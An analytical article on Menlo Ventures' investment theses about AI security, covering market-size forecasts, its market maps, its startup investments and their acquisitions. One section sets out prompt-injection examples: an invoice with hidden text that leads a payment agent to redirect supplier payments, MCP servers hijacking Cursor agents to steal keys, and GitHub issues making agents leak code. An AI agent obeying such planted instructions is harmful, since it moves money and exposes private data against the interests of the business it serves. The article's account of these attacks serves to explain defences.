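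Redaction shows how this can happen. Snowflake's *AI_REDACT for automated redaction of PII (General availability)* (2025) describes a built-in function that lets the data company's customers redact text where they already store it. Four months later, OpenAI released a redaction model that developers can download and customise, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026).

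A specialist can still compete on harder material. Limina, formerly Private AI, advertises support for more than 50 languages and 99.5% accuracy on doctors' conversations, according to TrustRadius' *What is Limina?*. But a business that only needs to remove names and account numbers from English emails now has less reason to pay for a separate product.

Funding figures offer some support for the same view. Mike Privette's analysis of three years of cybersecurity funding found that AI security accounted for 9% of deals but only 3% of the money, so its average deal was about a third the size of the cybersecurity average. These shares include products that use AI to defend ordinary computer systems, so security for AI alone received even less. Privette concluded that established vendors were absorbing the field, much as they had absorbed cloud security.

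PitchBook, by contrast, found that AI security companies had larger median deals than their peers. Both findings can be true, because a few very large deals elsewhere in cybersecurity would raise the sector's average without changing its median much. The two analyses may also count different companies.

A company that gets acquired can still be a big success. Google paid $32 billion for the cloud security company Wiz, about 17 times the combined price of the five companies on Menlo's map that also appear on Forrester's list. All the known sale prices for companies on the map are far lower than what Google paid for Wiz.

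Investors are still funding new entrants. Neo Security, which controls what AI agents can do, raised $100 million in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer*, 2026). Harmonic Security, which oversees employees' use of AI tools, raised $50 million in October and has more than 100 customers (Lagonsin, *Harmonic Security raises USD $50 million in Series B*, 2026). These investors evidently don't think the incumbents have shut new companies out of the market. But they needn't expect the startups to stay independent, because they can also profit if an incumbent buys them. Gartner expects more such purchases.

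Outcomes probably differ between categories. Established vendors have moved quickly into AI versions of things they already protected, such as code, training data and cloud systems. Prompts, agents and the tools agents use are less familiar, and startups such as HiddenLayer and Lasso still compete with established vendors to protect them. If either startup reported large revenues while remaining independent, that would be much better evidence for a lasting separate market than another funding round.

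## How did Menlo revise the thesis, and what did it invest in?

Menlo's original post was mostly about protecting language models. By July 2025 the firm was more concerned with AI agents and what they can access, and by 2026 it was writing mainly about AI for security, the use of AI to defend ordinary computer systems. Its investments moved in a similar direction. Of the six investments in the table below that Menlo made after the post, only Aurascape started out selling protection for AI.

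### From models to machine identities

The companion post, Menlo Ventures' *AI for Security* (2024), came out two days after the original. It covered eight jobs that generative AI could help security teams do, including training employees, reviewing code and investigating alerts. Menlo had already invested in two of the 12 companies the post recommended, Immersive Labs and Abnormal Security. One security chief Menlo consulted warned that AI tools for detecting attacks still raised far too many false alarms, which are also the main weakness of AI firewalls.

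In November 2024, Menlo Ventures' *The New Cybersecurity Checklist* (2024) listed five things the firm wanted from a security startup:

- a product built around AI from the start
- founders who know both security and AI
- AI agents that complete whole tasks
- new approaches to protecting data and identities
- ease of use

Identity was the important addition. A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses to get into other software, such as an API key, which works like a password for programs. Menlo wrote that these outnumber human identities by roughly ten to one and that no company had become the standard supplier of tools to manage them. It expected AI agents to make the problem worse. A month later Astrix, which sells a product for managing non-human identities, announced a funding round led by Menlo, so Menlo was probably already working on the deal when it published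 the checklist.

### How large a market did Menlo expect?

On 18 March 2025 Google announced that it would buy the cloud security company Wiz. The next day, in *The Next $100B Cybersecurity Opportunity* (2025), Menlo named five security markets that it expected AI to push past $10 billion and four that it expected to pass $100 billion. It put AI guardrails, another name for AI firewalls, in the $10 billion group. Menlo reasoned that nearly every large business was adopting AI and would need to control the AI's inputs and outputs. It also expected regulation and fear of public embarrassment to add to demand. Menlo didn't give the number of customers, price or date needed to check its forecast.

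Menlo also switched measures, from "$10B+ outcomes", meaning the value of companies such as Wiz, to $10 billion markets. A market's size is what all customers spend in a year. A company's price reflects the profits a buyer expects over many years, so it can be many times the company's annual revenue.

If a buyer pays 20 times revenue, a guardrail company would need $500 million in annual revenue to sell for $10 billion. Gartner estimates that customers spent a total of $508 million in 2026 on AI application security, the segment closest to guardrails, so the company would need almost all of that spending. Annual spending in the segment could be far below $10 billion, though, and still support such a sale.

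If the segment kept growing at the 68% Gartner expects for 2027, it would pass $10 billion in 2032, though growth usually slows as a market gets larger. On the same assumption, Gartner's total for all security for AI would pass $10 billion in 2029.

Some published forecasts are much higher because they cover a broader market. *Venture Bytes 130*, from the venture capital firm MVP, puts the "AI cybersecurity market" at $26 billion in 2025 and cites a Gartner projection of $172 billion by 2029. The 2025 figure is about 17 times Gartner's estimate for security for AI, so it probably includes AI for security too. Citi's *Securing enterprise agents* gives $25 billion today and $94 billion by 2030. The two forecasts start from almost the same figure, but MVP's grows by about 60% a year and Citi's by 24%. Neither forecast helps much in judging Menlo's prediction about guardrails.

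### Why did agents need more protection?

Menlo made its largest revision in July 2025, with *Security for Agents and Agents for Security* (2025). It argued that agents create four risks. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, accounts and bank so that it can pay suppliers:

- **Broad access.** The agent can also read payroll records that it doesn't need, because its login allows it to.
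- **Blind instruction following.** Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and it does. Ordinary logs don't show why.
- **Scale.** The agent sends hundreds of payments to the wrong account before anyone notices.
- **Unclear identity.** The bank's records show the finance manager's login, so investigators can't tell whether the manager or the agent made the payments.

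Blind instruction following is prompt injection, the weakness specific to LLMs. The other risks make a successful attack more damaging or harder to investigate. They also exist with ordinary automated software, so companies already know some ways to reduce them, such as giving each program its own login with few permissions.

Menlo wrote that threats to agents "are not just theoretical" and gave three examples. In one, malicious servers hijacked agents in the coding tool Cursor to steal login keys. In another, attackers planted text in GitHub issues, where developers report bugs, to make agents leak private code. These two examples fit Menlo's argument well, though Menlo named no victims.

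The third example was Asana, which makes project management software. On 1 May 2025 it released a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Asana later told investors that a flaw in this feature had "potentially" made some customers' data accessible to other users. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quoted Asana's notice to customers, Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and notified customers on 16 June. UpGuard reported no sign that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Asana's status notices, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the shutdown as maintenance until 16 June. The server came back online on 17 June.

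Menlo discussed this incident under the heading "A new class of attacks", but Asana said nobody had attacked it. Asana's server had failed to keep customers' data separate, which is an old kind of software bug, and no agent had followed a malicious instruction. The incident shows that connecting AI to company data can create a new way for the data to leak. But the bug was in Asana's own software, so customers could have done little with the products Menlo recommended except limit what they connected.

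Menlo also calculated that if an agent can use 10 tools a minute, and each tool can reach several systems, a compromised agent "could potentially touch hundreds of systems within an hour". Ten calls a minute does make 600 an hour, but many calls can go to the same system, and an agent with access to eight systems can touch at most eight, however many calls it makes.

If the agent had access to 1,000 systems and picked one at random for each call, 600 calls would reach about 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^600) ≈ 451 different systems. Menlo's figure of hundreds of systems is therefore possible, but only for an agent with very broad access. The number of systems is also a poor guide to the damage, since one call to a payment system can do more harm than 600 calls to a calendar.

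### How did the map change?

The 2025 map has four groups. "Build" products look for flaws in an agent before a company uses it. "Access" products give the agent its own identity and control what it can reach. "Run" products check the agent's requests while it works, or confine it to a restricted environment. "Observe and govern" products record its behaviour, apply company policy and test it for weaknesses.

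| Group | Menlo-backed | Others named in the text | Closest 2024 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Semgrep | Invariant Labs | Vulnerability scanning |
| Access and authentication | Astrix, Strata | Arcade, Clerk, Composio, Descope, Pomerium | None |
| Run | Cequence | MCP Guardian, MCP Run, Protect AI | AI firewall, detection and response |
| Observe and govern | Astrix, Obsidian, Relyance AI | Lakera, Straiker, Zenity | Governance, observability, red teaming |

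Access is new and improves on the 2024 map. Limiting an agent's permissions is close to what the NCSC recommends against prompt injection, and unlike a firewall, it works even when an attack goes undetected.

Menlo's revised text no longer mentioned federated learning, synthetic data or redaction, which protect data more than they control what an AI system does. Menlo complained that businesses were "focusing predominantly on safeguarding core AI infrastructure", such as LLMs and training data, although its own 2024 post had a similar focus.

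The later post also drops the prediction that businesses would buy governance first. Its new groups run from an agent's development to its use, and the last group covers both governance and observability. Only Protect AI and Lakera appear in the text of both posts.

### From protecting AI to using it

Menlo Ventures' *Agents for Security* (November 2025) is about AI agents that do the work of security staff. Menlo argued that startups selling these agents could displace incumbents, whose older products rely on human investigators. Incumbents often charge for each user or device, so they would lose revenue if they switched to charging for results. Customers have also spent one to two years installing and adapting the incumbents' products, which makes changes slow.

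These are good reasons to expect incumbents to be slow at building new products, but weaker reasons to expect them to lose, because they can buy startups instead, as several did with companies on the 2024 map. The long installations may even protect incumbents, since customers who have gone through one may not want another.

In February 2026, *Menlo's 2026 AI Cyber Summit* (2026) named two challenges for security chiefs: defending against attackers who use AI, and securing AI systems themselves. Menlo wrote that securing AI "will require an entirely new class of security capabilities". It had mapped startups meant to provide those capabilities two years earlier, but still described them as a future need. The rest of the report was mostly about using AI for security. In that part, Menlo acknowledged that state-backed attackers were using AI mainly for mundane tasks such as phishing, though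 it expected this to change quickly.

A month later, Menlo Ventures' *Agents for Security* (2026) turned to AI that attacks a customer's own systems to find weaknesses. Menlo argued that AI improves faster at attack than at defence because attacks give clear feedback. A break-in either works or fails, so developers can train a model by trial and error. Defenders get no such feedback, because blocking one route may leave nine others open.

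The post treats testing AI models and agents as a separate market from testing ordinary systems. Menlo considered it less well understood, because when a model gives a strange answer, it is often unclear whether the model is working as designed or an attacker has exploited a flaw. Menlo also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have their own red teams, with better access to their models than any outsider, and said it was uncertain how long they would keep using outside testers. Menlo itself owns part of Anthropic and also funds security startups.

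### What did Menlo invest in?

The table lists security investments that Menlo announced after the original post. Startups label their main funding rounds by letter, starting with Series A.

| Company | What it sells | Menlo's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Astrix | Control over the credentials that software uses | Led the $45m Series B, December 2024 |
| Semgrep | Tools that find flaws in code | Led the Series D, by March 2025 |
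| Aurascape | Control over employees' use of AI tools | Co-led the Series A, April 2025 |
| Clerk | Login systems for applications | Series C, between July and November 2025 |
| Zafran | Software that ranks and fixes security flaws | Led the Series C, between November 2025 and February 2026 |
| Armadin | AI agents that attack the customer's own systems | Joined $190m of launch funding, by March 2026 |

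Aurascape is the closest match to the 2024 thesis. According to SecurityWeek's *Aurascape Banks Hefty $50 Million to Mitigate 'Shadow AI' Risks*, it launched with $50 million from investors led by Menlo and Mayfield and aimed to tackle "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved. In *Investing in Aurascape* (2025), Menlo described the product as an inline proxy paired with an endpoint agent. The endpoint agent is ordinary software on an employee's laptop, not an AI agent. In such products, it typically sends the laptop's web traffic through the proxy, a server between the employee and the AI service.

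Suppose an engineer pastes unreleased source code into a personal chatbot account. The proxy decrypts the traffic, identifies the chatbot and extracts the engineer's message. It checks the message against company policy, then either blocks it or re-encrypts it and sends it on. The proxy can stop the code from leaving because it is inline, meaning that traffic has to pass through it, whereas a tool that only reads logs could report the leak only afterwards.

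Menlo wrote that Aurascape could decode more than 1,500 applications. Each application formats messages differently, so Aurascape has to adapt its decoding whenever a developer changes the format. The product also can't see what an employee types into a personal phone that doesn't use the proxy. Menlo promised "minimal false positives" but gave no rate. Aurascape has since added a gateway for AI agents that use MCP, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Aurascape News & Updates*, so its product has expanded in the same direction as Menlo's thesis.

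Astrix is the clearest financial success so far. Its software finds the credentials that programs use and removes those that are out of date or give too much access. For example, a company might have connected a scheduling tool to its email in 2022 and forgotten it, leaving a working credential for a thief to steal. According to Menlo Ventures' *Congratulations to Astrix Security on Their Anticipated Acquisition by Cisco* (2026), Astrix launched a full product for securing AI agents only in early 2026. Menlo had therefore put Astrix on the agent map while that product was still in development.

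Cisco announced in May 2026 that it would buy Astrix. Security Boulevard's *Cisco Fortifies AI Defenses with Acquisition of Astrix Security* (2026) noted that Cisco didn't disclose the price. Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* put it at about $400 million, above the $250 million to $350 million that The Information had reported in April. At $400 million, the price would be 4.7 times the $85 million that Astrix had raised. Menlo's profit depends on the size of its stake and what it paid, and its announcement gives neither.

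The sale supports Menlo's bet on identity, but Menlo's first map, from February 2024, had no category for Astrix, which was already three years old. Astrix's founders, Jackson and Gour (2026), recalled in *A New Chapter* that there were "no market maps" for what they did when they started the company. Like many of the companies on Menlo's first map, Astrix is becoming part of an incumbent's product range.

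Armadin and Zafran are investments in AI for security. Kevin Mandia founded Armadin, and Accel led its funding, with Menlo among several other investors, according to The CyberWire. Menlo hasn't published how much it put into each company, so the list doesn't show how it divided its money among the ideas it backed.

### Can readers trust the 2025 map?

Menlo had invested in six of the 18 companies and projects in the 2025 text, and in none of the 19 startups in its original post. It disclosed its investments with asterisks, but didn't explain how it chose the companies or which ones it left out. The overlap is greatest in monitoring, where Menlo had invested in three of the four companies it named for tracking agents' behaviour (Astrix, Obsidian and Relyance AI). A business choosing a monitoring product has good reason to look well beyond that list.

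Menlo presumably studied the six before investing, and a firm that believes in a market will naturally own companies in it, so the overlap doesn't mean that their products are poor. Other investors and buyers have also chosen companies from the map that Menlo didn't own. Snyk bought Invariant Labs, and incumbents bought Protect AI and Lakera. Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026 from investors including SoftBank (Dina, 2026, *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*), and Straiker had raised $64 million in June (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). These deals suggest that Menlo could spot companies that attract money, but they aren't evidence that the products stop attacks.

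A missing asterisk doesn't guarantee that Menlo is neutral, either. Menlo recommended Semgrep in February 2024, Clerk in July 2025 and Zafran in November 2025, all without asterisks, and later invested in each. Its maps are partly lists of companies it might want to invest in. That was also true of the original map, even though Menlo declared no stake in the 19 startups it described there.
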